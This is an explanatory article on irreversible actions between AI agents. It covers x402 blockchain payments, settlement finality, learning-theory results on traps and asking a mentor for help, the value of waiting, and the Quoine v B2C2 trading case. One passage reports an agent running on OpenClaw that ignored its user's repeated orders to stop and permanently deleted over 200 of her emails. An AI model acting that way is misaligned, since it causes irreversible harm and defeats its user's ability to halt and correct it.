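# Irreversible actions between AI agents

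## What makes an action between agents irreversible

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as making payments or sending messages, as well as producing text. Some actions between agents are irreversible, meaning that afterwards nobody is both able and willing to restore the earlier state at an acceptable cost. Banks and stock exchanges have long had rules about when a payment or trade becomes permanent, and much of the vocabulary for irreversible actions comes from them. When both sides are AI agents, the counterparty (the other side of a transaction or interaction) may act on what it receives before any person has looked at it.

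Suppose a travel company's AI agent wants to buy a table of current hotel prices from another company's AI agent, which compiles such tables and sells them for a few cents. They use x402, an open protocol that began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and lets software pay for a resource through the web request that fetches it. In the sequence Coinbase describes, the buyer first requests the table, and the seller's server replies with a price, a recipient and the payment options it accepts. The buying agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server sends the signature to a facilitator, a service that checks and submits payments, and the facilitator confirms that the signature is valid. The selling agent then compiles the table. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment only after the table is compiled, and delivers the table once the facilitator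 reports success.

The server in the middle is an automated program, meaning software that acts by fixed rules without a person approving each step. A trading algorithm is another example. Automated programs should be distinguished from AI agents because, as Marino and Juels (2026) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, older usage applied "agent" to any software that pursues a human-given goal on its own.

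Either side can withdraw without penalty until the buying agent signs a permission to move USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. After that, the buyer has only a short time to get out. USDC balances are held in a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), a draft standard for such permissions, sets out the conditions for a transfer. The contract checks that the current time is between a start and an expiry chosen by the buyer, that nobody has used the permission before, and that the signature is the buyer's. If all of this holds, the contract marks the permission as used and moves the money. An optional function lets the buyer try to cancel before that happens.

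The time between signature and transfer is a cancellation window, the period after an action when someone can still stop or reverse it. In Kim and colleagues' sample code, the permission lasts an hour. In the hotel example, the real window is roughly the time the seller needs to compile the table plus the time settlement takes. Coinbase aims for settlement within 900 milliseconds in 95% of cases on Base, one of the blockchains it supports. A person watching the exchange would have little chance to intervene.

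The payment becomes irreversible at settlement, and delivery of the table becomes irreversible one step later, when the buying agent has the table and can read or resell it. If the table is wrong or never arrives, the buyer has already paid. Securities markets guard against this with delivery versus payment. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the central bank committee CPMI, defines this as a link that lets delivery occur if and only if payment occurs. The x402 sequence has no such link between the transfer and a usable table.

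An agent can also pay twice if it retries a payment that the facilitator reports as pending, meaning the transaction has been sent to the blockchain but not yet confirmed. Resubmitting the same permission is harmless because the contract rejects one it has already used, but signing a new permission can charge the buyer again. Coinbase warns developers to check the first transaction before retrying. The mistake is easy to build into an agent because software normally retries after an apparent failure.

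### Restoration and compensation

If the hotel seller agrees to a refund, it sends the buyer a new transfer, and the first payment stays on the ledger. This refund is a form of compensation, which means making up for an effect that stays in place. Replacing a password is another example. Restoration means returning the affected state to what it was before the action.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration, as part of a scheme that sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes:

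1. Someone or something recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history that is still accessible or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person stepping in.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The conditions are independent of each other. For example, an audit log may record everything an agent changed even though the agent has no permission to change it back.

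The second condition also makes the test depend on who is acting. Waghmare and Sufi ask what an agent could undo with the authority and recovery tools it already has. An agent that cannot undo an action may have an owner, a bank or a system administrator who can. The action is fully irreversible only when all of these people are also unable or unwilling to help, or when their help would cost too much. Unwillingness matters a good deal, because the hotel seller can send the money back but the buyer cannot force it to.

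An AI agent that works alone on its owner's files can often satisfy all three conditions. When there is a counterparty, the third tends to fail, because agents send messages, orders and payments for the other side to act on. Suppose the selling agent mistakenly sends a table that includes the confidential rates its company pays to hotels. It has the correct version on file and permission to swap the two. But the buying agent may have read the table within a second, booked rooms based on it and passed it to a third company's agent. Each of those steps changed a system that the seller does not control, and the seller probably has no record of most of them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message.

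Reversing an action can also destroy work done since. If a colleague has edited a shared file after the agent's mistake, restoring the old copy erases the colleague's edits along with the mistake. The more parties have built on the changed state, the more they would lose if the old one were restored exactly, and at some point restoring it is no longer acceptable, even if it is still technically possible.

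When a loss can be compensated but not reversed, how much that matters depends on what was lost. It usually matters little for money, since one dollar is as good as another. Replacing a leaked password makes the old one useless, which is nearly as good as undoing the leak if it is done in time. Nothing equivalent can be done for a leaked medical record. Waghmare and Sufi caution that the availability of a refund does not show that the remaining consequences are limited, because people can suffer harm while they wait for it.

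### Physical fact, technical design and rule

Irreversibility has three different sources, and they call for different remedies.

Some actions are physically irreversible. Nobody can unburn a building or make a person forget a secret on request, whatever their authority or goodwill. The owner can put up a new building, but this only compensates for the loss.

Technical design is the second source of irreversibility, and blockchains are the main example. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in common, with no administrator who can correct an entry. Marino and Juels contrast this with ordinary money, which mostly has to pass through banks, so a bank or the government overseeing it can halt a transfer or freeze an account. On a blockchain, they write, "accounts can never be frozen, transactions cannot be halted or reversed", and not even the creator of a smart contract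 can alter its code after deployment. This is a little too strong. Marino and Juels themselves allow that a party in control of most of a network's computers could interfere with transactions. They also note that companies keep some control in certain places, chiefly the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money and the custodial wallets in which a company stores its customers' keys. The lack of an undo is also a design choice, since a designer can write a waiting period or a refund into a smart contract in advance.

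The third source is a rule, in a contract or a law, that forbids reversal even though reversal would be easy. One example is settlement finality, the point after which nobody can revoke a payment or trade under the system's rules. CPMI calls final settlement "a legally defined moment". Under CBUAE's *Article (7): Settlement Finality* (2020), a rule of the central bank of the United Arab Emirates for retail payment systems, finality removes every right that the law would otherwise give anyone to have a transfer reversed. CBUAE applies the same definition to the systems that carry large payments between banks. A clerk could type the opposite entry in seconds, but the law forbids this so that whoever receives the money can spend it without worrying that a court will later take it back. By contrast, a transfer is provisional if at least one party keeps the right to revoke it.

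The same action can be reversible in one of these senses and irreversible in another. A bank transfer to the wrong account is technically trivial to undo, but a finality rule may forbid undoing it. A court may order a thief to return stolen cryptocurrency, but nobody can carry out the order without the thief's private key. A company that accidentally publishes a customer's file can take the page down, and the law may well require it to, but everyone who has read the file still knows what was in it. A claim that an action "can be reversed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which obstacle it refers to. Legislators can change rules and engineers can redesign future systems, but these changes usually don't help someone whose payment has already gone through.

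### Who can reverse a payment, and for how long

These differences are easiest to see in payments, since the same sum can be sent by card, instant bank transfer or blockchain.

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. A cardholder who does not get what they paid for can complain to the bank that issued the card, and the bank can dispute the transaction and recover the money from the merchant's side, whether or not the merchant agrees. This is called a chargeback. According to Chargebacks911, a trade site, Visa cardholders have at most 120 days from the transaction or the expected delivery date to dispute a payment, and in some situations less. A Visa notice about merchants that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic gave card issuers the same 120 days, counted from the last date the customer expected the goods or services. A dispute also needs valid grounds, which Visa (2024) lists as including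 goods that never arrived, goods that differ from their description, counterfeits and misrepresentation. An AI agent's mistaken order from an honest merchant does not obviously fall under any of these, so paying by card only partly protects the agent's owner from the agent's own errors.

An instant bank transfer has no comparable period. FedNow, the instant payment service that the US Federal Reserve launched in July 2023, runs at all hours, and its transfers are irrevocable, according to the payments company Tazapay. The Federal Reserve's operating procedures do provide for a "return request" and a "payment return", but the payer's bank can only ask for the money back, and the payee's side decides whether to send it. If the payee has emptied the account, there may be nothing to return.

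An ordinary x402 payment on a blockchain settles in about a second. After that, nobody can reverse it, and there is no bank to ask for help. Coinbase acknowledges that this protects sellers from fraudulent chargebacks and leaves buyers responsible for choosing whom to pay. Its directory of paid services gives buyers limited help with that choice, since it lists any service that has settled a payment, and Coinbase doesn't claim that the services' answers are correct.

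Coinbase also offers checkouts on the same blockchain that split a payment into two stages, authorisation and capture. Coinbase's *Authorization* explains that the first stage places a hold on the buyer's funds and the seller collects them in the second. The seller can later refund all or part of the sum through the same checkout. This is closer to a card payment, but the seller still has to start the refund, whereas a card issuer can act against the seller's wishes. Card payments are reversible mostly because a third party can decide disputes, and splitting a payment into two stages does not by itself provide one.

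### Irreversible and severe

Whether an action can be reversed is a separate question from how bad its outcome is, and Waghmare and Sufi explicitly do not offer reversibility as a substitute for judging the latter. A cent that an agent sends to a mistyped blockchain address can't be recovered, but the loss hardly matters. When a supplier goes bankrupt after taking a $40,000 card order, the loss is serious, yet the card issuer may be able to recover all of it. That loss can also become permanent if the buyer first notices the problem after the deadline for disputes.

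Many of the safeguards developers put on irreversible payments limit their size without making them reversible. Coinbase's software for agents that make payments lets an owner cap each payment, cap total spending over a rolling period and restrict which recipients the agent may pay. If the software cannot determine whether a payment went through, it counts the money as spent, so accounting errors leave the agent under its limit. These controls bound the loss from a bad purchase and leave the agent with funds to do better next time. An agent with no cap could lose its whole balance in one step. If it needs money to earn money, it is then in what learning theorists call a trap, a state it cannot leave whatever it does.

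## Why a mistake that cannot be undone is harder to learn from

There is a reasonable argument that AI agents will become safer with use, because people will notice failures and find their causes, and developers will fix them. This is fairly convincing for chatbots. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper about when agents should decline to act, points out that a user who reads a wrong answer can correct the model or ignore it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. If an agent with access to tools makes the same error, the effects outlast the conversation, and an early wrong step can limit which corrections are still possible later.

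Irreversibility mainly weakens the last premise, that the next interaction goes better. This premise assumes that whoever suffered the failure can still have a next interaction, and that later gains can make up for the earlier loss. The argument also assumes that noticing a failure leaves enough time to respond. Some of the other premises still hold, since companies can still deploy agents and a permanent loss is often easier to notice than a temporary one.

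*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which that assumption failed, between an AI agent and its own user. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent running on the software OpenClaw start to delete the emails in her inbox. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She had noticed the failure immediately and knew what she wanted to do about it, but once the emails were gone, she could only be more careful next time.

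### Two buttons

Suppose a learner has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 every round forever and one that always gives 0. The learner does not know which is which, and its first press is final. Learning theorists judge a learner by its regret, the difference between its total reward and the total that the best available course would have given. Over T rounds, the best course here gives a total of T.

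Under any rule, the learner presses the left button with some probability p. The expected regret is pT if the left button is the bad one and (1 − p)T if the right button is. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. A coin flip gives exactly T/2 in both cases, so no rule has a better worst case.

If the learner can switch, it presses either button and moves to the other if the payoff was 0. It loses at most one round, however large T is. Over 1,000 rounds, the worst-case expected regret is at least 500 if the first press is final, compared with a loss of at most 1 if it is not. In both versions, a single press reveals which button pays, but when that press is final, the learner cannot use the information to correct a wrong choice.

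*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a very similar example. A learner gets a reward of 1 per round as long as it takes one action, but if it takes the other, it enters a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment the actions swap roles, and no algorithm can do well in both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Kosoy defines a trap as a state after which the learner's regret must grow at least in proportion to time.

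Most theoretical guarantees for learning algorithms rely on the assumption that mistakes are recoverable. Theorists usually want sublinear regret, which means that the average regret per round falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. A learner can achieve this if it can try everything and make up for its bad attempts later. Theorists therefore assume that the learner can always get from any state to any other, or they reset it to the start at intervals. Plaut and colleagues also criticise a less obvious approach, which compares the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, an agent that lost its whole balance on Monday performs perfectly from Tuesday onwards, because none of its remaining options earn anything.

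More exploration does not solve the problem either. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment must "try everything" infinitely often. As a result, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or moves out of the agent's reach.

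### Asking for help before acting

The two-button learner does badly because it knows nothing before its first press. Someone who already knew the buttons could tell it which one to choose. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor, meaning a supervisor who shows what they would do in the current situation. The learner never observes how risky its actions are and instead relies on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, advice that was good in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two. The goal is for the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run to come close to the mentor's, which is stricter than keeping the average risk per round low.

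Even with a mentor who never fails, a learner cannot in general avoid catastrophe without constant supervision. If it asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches one in the worst case. The proof divides situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section is useless in the others. A learner that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate. For example, a learner that guesses wrongly 100,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each time, has about a 0.005% chance of avoiding one. This is worrying for agents that make many small decisions that each look harmless.

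Learning is easier if the learner could pick up the mentor's policy under ordinary, harmless conditions. This requires the policy to belong to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are also spread out enough. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of decisions a class can produce. Under these conditions, the learner can follow its own best guess in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Its excess risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero as the run gets longer.

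The 2025 paper extends this to learners that must also earn a high reward. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. This is sublinear, so the learner eventually becomes self-sufficient, but it can take a very long time. Over a million rounds, the formula gives about 32,000 questions when n is 1, about 316,000 when n is 5 and about 534,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and nobody knows how to build one.

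The similarity assumption seems especially doubtful in dealings between agents, because a dishonest counterparty has an incentive to make a fraudulent request resemble the honest ones the agent has already seen. Timing is also a problem, because x402 payments settle so quickly that the agent has to ask before it signs.

Under stronger assumptions, the learner can ask for help much less often. Kosoy assumes a finite number of possible environments and an advisor who never enters traps and sometimes takes the best action. For a planning horizon of 10,000 rounds, the regret is then on the order of 1,000, and the learner hands around 10 decisions to the advisor. These figures again leave out constants, which grow steeply with the number of environments.

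The learner in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) is pessimistic. It starts out believing that a very large negative reward is possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying a novel scheme. It hands control to a mentor whenever the reward it expects falls below a threshold, and also at random intervals that become rarer over time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner comes close to or beats its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of T rounds, or about 10,000 rounds in a million, ignoring constants. No computer could run this idealised learner exactly, and it can only be as safe as its mentors.

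A learner without a mentor can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyses a model in which declining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. A learner that always acts in the first round, as standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret. The paper's algorithm acts only in situations fairly close to those where its existing policy works, and stops acting in any kind of situation where the results turn out clearly bad. Its regret is sublinear if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and rewards change gradually between similar situations. But the learner learns nothing by declining. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and an agent that deals mainly with strangers may be close to this case.

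### The value of waiting

Economists reached a similar conclusion about land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in work from the same year, studied irreversible development when the benefits of preserving the land are still uncertain. If the decision maker can expect to learn more about those benefits, preservation has extra value, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

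Suppose an action gains an agent 10 with probability 0.9 and loses it 60 with probability 0.1. The agent could act now, or it could give up 1 to wait, find out which case it is in, and act only in the good case. The last row of the table shows what the action would be worth if the agent could give up 2 to undo it.

| Option | Good case (0.9) | Bad case (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, no undo | 10 | −60 | 3 |
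| Wait and learn | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Act now, undo if bad | 10 | −2 | 8.8 |

Acting now has a positive average result, so an agent that checks only whether the action is worth taking would go ahead and miss a gain of 5 from waiting. Being able to undo the action is even better than waiting, because the agent would need to undo it only one time in ten but would have to wait every time.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, works out how two standard measures of the value of waiting are related. The Dixit–Pindyck option value, from investment theory, is the net gain from waiting, which is 5 here. Quasi-option value measures only the gain from learning. An agent that waited, learned nothing and acted anyway would earn 2 on average, so the information is worth 6.

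Waiting is better than acting immediately only if the probability of the bad case, multiplied by the loss of 60, exceeds the cost of waiting. If waiting costs 1, the break-even probability is 1 in 60. If the bad case has a probability of 1 in 1,000, acting immediately earns 9.93 on average and waiting earns 8.99. Making an agent pause before every small, routine payment would therefore probably lose its owner money.

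The 8.8 for the undo option is also somewhat optimistic, because it depends on the agent always noticing the bad case before the cancellation window closes. If the agent notices only half of the bad cases in time, the average falls to 5.9, which is worse than waiting. It would have to notice about 86% of them in time to do as well as waiting.

### Learning from someone else's loss

The best reply to this argument is that real agents, unlike the two-button learner, are not alone. An agent that suffers a permanent loss cannot retry, but others can learn from it. If 1,000 learners face the same two buttons, one can press first while the rest watch. The group's worst-case expected regret is then about T/2 in total, or T/2,000 per learner.

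People and animals often learn to avoid fatal dangers they have never experienced. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes an artificial learner modelled on this ability. It uses a memory of a few examples to avoid states that would end its run. The paper also notes a danger in teaching avoidance. A self-driving car that learned to avoid anything resembling a hazard might avoid all other vehicles, even though it needs to share the road with them.

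Suppose one developer's agents carry out 1,000,000 interactions a day in total. One interaction in a million fails, and the developer needs three days to fix the cause after seeing the first failure. A customer whose single agent has 100 interactions a day would wait about 27 years, on average, to see a failure. The developer would see one after about a day. About three more would happen before the fix is ready, so about four customers would suffer a loss. Without a fix, there would be about 365 failures a year.

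Suppose each failure costs a customer $1,000. If each loss can be reversed for $20, all four customers get their money back and the total cost is about $80. If the losses are permanent, the total is $4,000. In both cases the fix prevents about 99% of the first year's failures, so the reply is correct that the fleet learns just as fast from permanent losses as from recoverable ones. But when the losses are permanent, the four customers bear the cost of an improvement that mostly benefits other people, and they stay worse off unless the developer compensates them.

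This calculation holds only if the loss is bounded. At one cent per interaction, the fleet would earn $3.65 million a year and need almost 14 years to earn back a single permanent loss of $50 million. The developer might go out of business before it could apply the fix.

At one failure a day, a three-day repair has only about a 5% chance of finishing before the next failure. Even with a three-hour repair, there would be a 12% chance of another failure in the meantime. A larger fleet does not help. With ten times as many interactions, the first failure shows up sooner, but about 30 customers suffer a failure during the three-day repair instead of three. The developer could switch off the smaller fleet during the three-day repair. This would cost $30,000 in lost income and prevent about three failures, so it makes sense if each failure does more than about $10,000 of permanent damage.

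These figures also rest on the assumption that failures are accidental. Some counterparties look for weaknesses and may learn from the first failure how to cause another. If such copying raises the failure rate to one in a thousand, 3,000 customers suffer a loss in the three days.

The developer also has to hear about the failure and be able to trace it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes "displaced effects", which fall on people outside the interaction. Those people may not know that an agent caused the harm or whom to tell. If only one failure in ten is reported to the developer, about ten people will suffer a loss before the repair begins, and about 13 before it is finished.

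Designers can learn from a permanent loss when the loss is limited, its cause is visible and the fix arrives before the next failure. They have done so after bots bought loan collateral for almost nothing and after missiles hit allied aircraft, as later sections describe. But a large fleet discovers failures quickly because many agents act at once, and for the same reason the next failure will often happen before the fix arrives.

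Developers can also try to learn from smaller mistakes. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that a learner without a mentor might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, much as someone who has had food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. Their model does not yet include this. In an agent that makes payments, a flaw that causes a two-cent loss may later cause a $50 million one. The small loss is only useful if somebody investigates it, and people tend not to investigate losses that small.

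### Why some actions should be final

One problem with making every action reversible is that a right to reverse often just moves the loss to the other side. If the buyer in the hotel example could take back its payment after reading the price table, it would keep the information and the seller would have worked for nothing. The reversal could also spread, because a seller that had already passed the money on to its data supplier would need either a reserve or a right to reverse that payment too. Settlement finality protects recipients from such reversals.

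Finality also makes promises and threats credible. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out this idea in the 1950s, writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a dataset that costs the seller $60 to supply. Both would gain from any price in between, and nothing in the situation determines which one they will agree on. Now suppose the buying agent puts its money into a smart contract that can pay at most $65 for the dataset, and nobody can change the contract or take the money out. If the selling agent can see this, it has to choose between $65 and no sale. A limit that the buyer could raise later would have much less effect, because the seller could hold out for more.

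This tactic fails if the selling agent has meanwhile bound itself to accept no less than $95, because neither side can then back down, and together they lose the $40 the sale would have been worth. Two fast agents could easily both commit before either has seen the other's commitment.

Other commitments benefit both sides. A seller could put a $5 deposit into a smart contract that pays it to the buyer if the data never arrives. Assuming the contract can detect whether the data arrived, the seller has nothing to gain by taking a $1 payment and disappearing. The deposit protects the buyer only if the seller can't withdraw it at will.

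It is less obvious whether irreversibility helps cooperation that builds up over time. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyses a game in which two players choose in every round how much to cooperate, and neither can ever reduce their level. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's. Irreversibility prevents backsliding, but it also removes the usual punishment for cheating in a repeated game, which is to withdraw cooperation. A player can only respond to a cheat by refusing to cooperate more.

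In one example, a player's payoff in each round is the other player's level of cooperation minus half the square of their own. The best level for both is 1, where each earns 0.5 per round. A payoff in the next round is worth 0.8 times as much as the same payoff now. Suppose the players agree to go straight to level 1. A player who keeps the agreement earns 0.5 per round forever, which is worth 2.5 in total. A player who cheats and stays at 0 earns 1 per round forever, which is worth 5, because the other player cannot withdraw their cooperation. If they could, the cheat would earn 1 once and nothing afterwards, so both players would do better to keep the agreement.

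When nobody can withdraw cooperation, the players have to hold some of it back. The best path they can sustain by moving together starts at 0.4 and continues with 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59. Each level is the square of the previous one divided by 1.6, plus 0.4. The levels rise towards 0.8 but never reach it. At every point, the prospect of further increases is just enough to stop a player from cheating. This no longer works close to full cooperation, because another joint increase would gain the players almost nothing, while a player who refused would still avoid the full loss from their own step. More patient players get closer to 1. The final shortfall is fairly small, since two players at 0.8 each earn 0.48 per round, but they lose a lot during the slow start.

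Lockwood and Thomas say Schelling was perhaps the first to see that irreversibility leads to gradual steps. One of their applications is disarmament, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed.

Another application is contributions to a shared project, which two companies might leave to their agents. Suppose that every dollar paid in is eventually worth 60 cents to each company. A company then loses 40 cents on each dollar it contributes, although the two companies together gain 20 cents. Suppose also that they would like to contribute $100 each, and that a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents to them now. In the best plan they can sustain, each pays about $26 in the first round, $19 in the second and $14 in the third. The payments keep shrinking, and their total approaches $100 but never reaches it. If a dollar in the next round were worth two-thirds of a dollar or less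 to them now, neither company would contribute anything.

The plan also works only if the companies don't know which round will be the last. In a known last round, neither company would pay, because there would be no future contributions to lose. That removes the reason to pay in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. Two agents that meet only for a single purchase are already in their last round, so small steps cannot protect the buyer. It needs something like a deposit from the seller, or a third party that can reverse the payment.

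## Trades between algorithms that exchanges cancelled afterwards

An exchange can act as the third party that reverses a payment. It keeps the accounts of both sides, so it can undo a trade by changing a few entries, even if the side that profited objects. But its rules may forbid this, and an exchange that breaks them may have to pay for doing so.

In April 2017, Quoine, a company in Singapore that ran a cryptocurrency exchange, cancelled a group of trades made at about 250 times the market price. B2C2, the trading firm that had profited from them, sued. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained what went wrong and who was liable in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Automated programs made all the trades, and the court's reasoning depends on the fact that none of these programs was an AI agent.

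### How the order book emptied

Quoine ran an exchange where customers could trade ether (ETH) for bitcoin (BTC). An electronic order book listed the prices and amounts of their offers to buy and sell. Many offers came from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. Quoine was the largest market maker on its own exchange, with about 98% of such trades by its chief technical officer's estimate. Its market-making program used prices from other exchanges to set its own orders.

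On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the login passwords of several critical systems, but its staff overlooked the matching changes needed in the market-making program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ETH for BTC. No error message appeared, because the setting for such messages was off. Over the next six days customers gradually used up the existing orders.

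Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ETH from Quoine to trade with. The exchange's software constantly checked whether borrowers could still repay by simulating the cost of closing their positions at the prices currently in the order book. Late on 19 April, the book held so few orders that both borrowers appeared unable to repay. The software began closing their positions, as it would have done in a genuine default, by placing market orders to buy ETH on their behalf. A market order buys at the best available price, however high, so these orders took the cheapest offers first and then increasingly expensive ones.

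B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on each side of the book. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote almost all of the program, had foreseen that the book might be empty. The program needed at least one price to work from, so he gave it a fallback of 10 BTC per ETH for its sell orders. He had begun with a very high number, lowered it to 50 and then settled on 10, which he thought would not trip the exchange's circuit breaker. On 19 April the fallback took effect, and B2C2's program offered ETH at 9.99999 and 10 BTC. The forced buy orders matched those offers.

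In total, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ETH for 3,092.517116 BTC. At the market rate of about 0.04 BTC per ETH, the ether was worth roughly 12.4 BTC, so B2C2 received about 3,080 BTC above the market price. The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine* puts the profit at $3.7 million at the time, which implies that the ether was worth about $15,000.

The borrowers did not have this much bitcoin. One of them, Pulsar, owned only about 13.5 BTC, but its forced orders spent about 3,000. Quoine's software did not check whether borrowers could pay for what it bought in their name. It credited B2C2 with the full amount and left the borrowers with negative balances.

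### The reversal the next day

According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), B2C2's two founders monitored its trading only between 8 am and 6 pm GMT, so nobody was watching when the trades went through. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Later that day, Quoine's chief technical officer, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, cancelled the trades and reversed the entries in all the accounts.

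Quoine reversed the trades within a day, which restored the borrowers' accounts but did not quite put B2C2 back where it had been. B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the credited bitcoin, roughly 1,000 BTC, on nine other exchanges, and Quoine could not cancel those sales. If B2C2 had sold at ordinary prices, it could buy the same amount back at little cost, unless bitcoin had risen in the meantime.

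### A contract that called filled orders irreversible

Quoine told customers in its terms of use that they would be notified once an order was filled and that "such an action is irreversible". Filled orders were irreversible only by rule, since Quoine was able to change the entries and did so. B2C2 argued that the reversal broke the contract, and the trial judge and four of the five appeal judges agreed.

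Quoine replied that the clause applied only to its customers. The majority found no such limit in the clause's wording. The sentences before and after it protected Quoine from liability, so that part of the contract clearly concerned Quoine too. Quoine also asked the court to add an unwritten right to reverse trades at abnormal prices after a technical error. Singapore courts can add a term to a contract only where the parties left a gap. This contract already covered the reversal of filled orders, and an unwritten exception would have contradicted it.

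Quoine's best argument on the contract relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website on 22 March 2017, four weeks before the trades. The statement warned that the system might produce an "aberrant value" for a price and that Quoine might cancel a resulting transaction. All the judges agreed that the statement had not become part of the contract, because Quoine had put it online without telling customers that their terms had changed. The majority added that it would not have helped Quoine anyway, because they read it as covering only prices that Quoine's own system had got wrong. B2C2's program had quoted the price Boonen gave it, and Quoine's program had bought at the best price available, as its designers intended. A broader reading would have let Quoine cancel any trade between other people that it considered unreasonable.

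B2C2 did not get the bitcoin back. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to return it because the price had risen so much since 2017 that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The appeal judges also rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it, comparing a customer's balance to a bank deposit, which is a debt the bank owes. B2C2 was left with a claim for damages, which it expected the court to assess over several months, according to The Block. The clause made Quoine liable for reversing the trades but did not stop it from doing so. Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, noted that one of the borrowers might still end up bearing the loss.

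### What the programmer knew

The trial judge called the law of mistake the hardest part of the case. Singapore has two rules for a contract that one side entered by mistake. The common law rule makes the contract void if the mistake concerned a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. The second rule comes from equity, a more flexible body of law that courts developed to prevent unjust results. It lets a court set the contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known about the mistake, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

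Both rules depend on what one party knew about the other when they made the contract. On the night of 19 April, neither party knew that a contract existed. If that were enough to defeat a claim of mistake, the law of mistake could not be used against anyone who traded through a program.

The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. Such a program can only do what its programmer wrote, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made, so if Boonen had learned on 15 April that Quoine's market-making program was down and had left his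 own program running to profit from it, having set the fallback price innocently would not have protected him.

Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and he had not considered how the exchange treated borrowers. The judge found it a coincidence that he changed his program on 13 April, the same day as the password change. According to the majority, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know about the borrowers' mistake. His email fell outside the relevant period because he sent it after the trades. The majority also thought the email counted in his favour, because someone who had planned to profit from a breakdown would probably not have reported it first thing in the morning.

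The majority also doubted that there had been the right kind of mistake. The borrowers believed that the exchange would work properly, but that belief concerned the circumstances of the trade and not its terms, which were to buy at the best available price. The distinction goes back to *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing they were old. Such a buyer has to keep the bargain unless the age of the oats was one of its terms, even if the seller noticed the error and said nothing.

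### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed with the majority about the contract and the common law, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. He reasoned that any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that they resulted from a fundamental error. B2C2 recognised the error as soon as a person looked at the trades.

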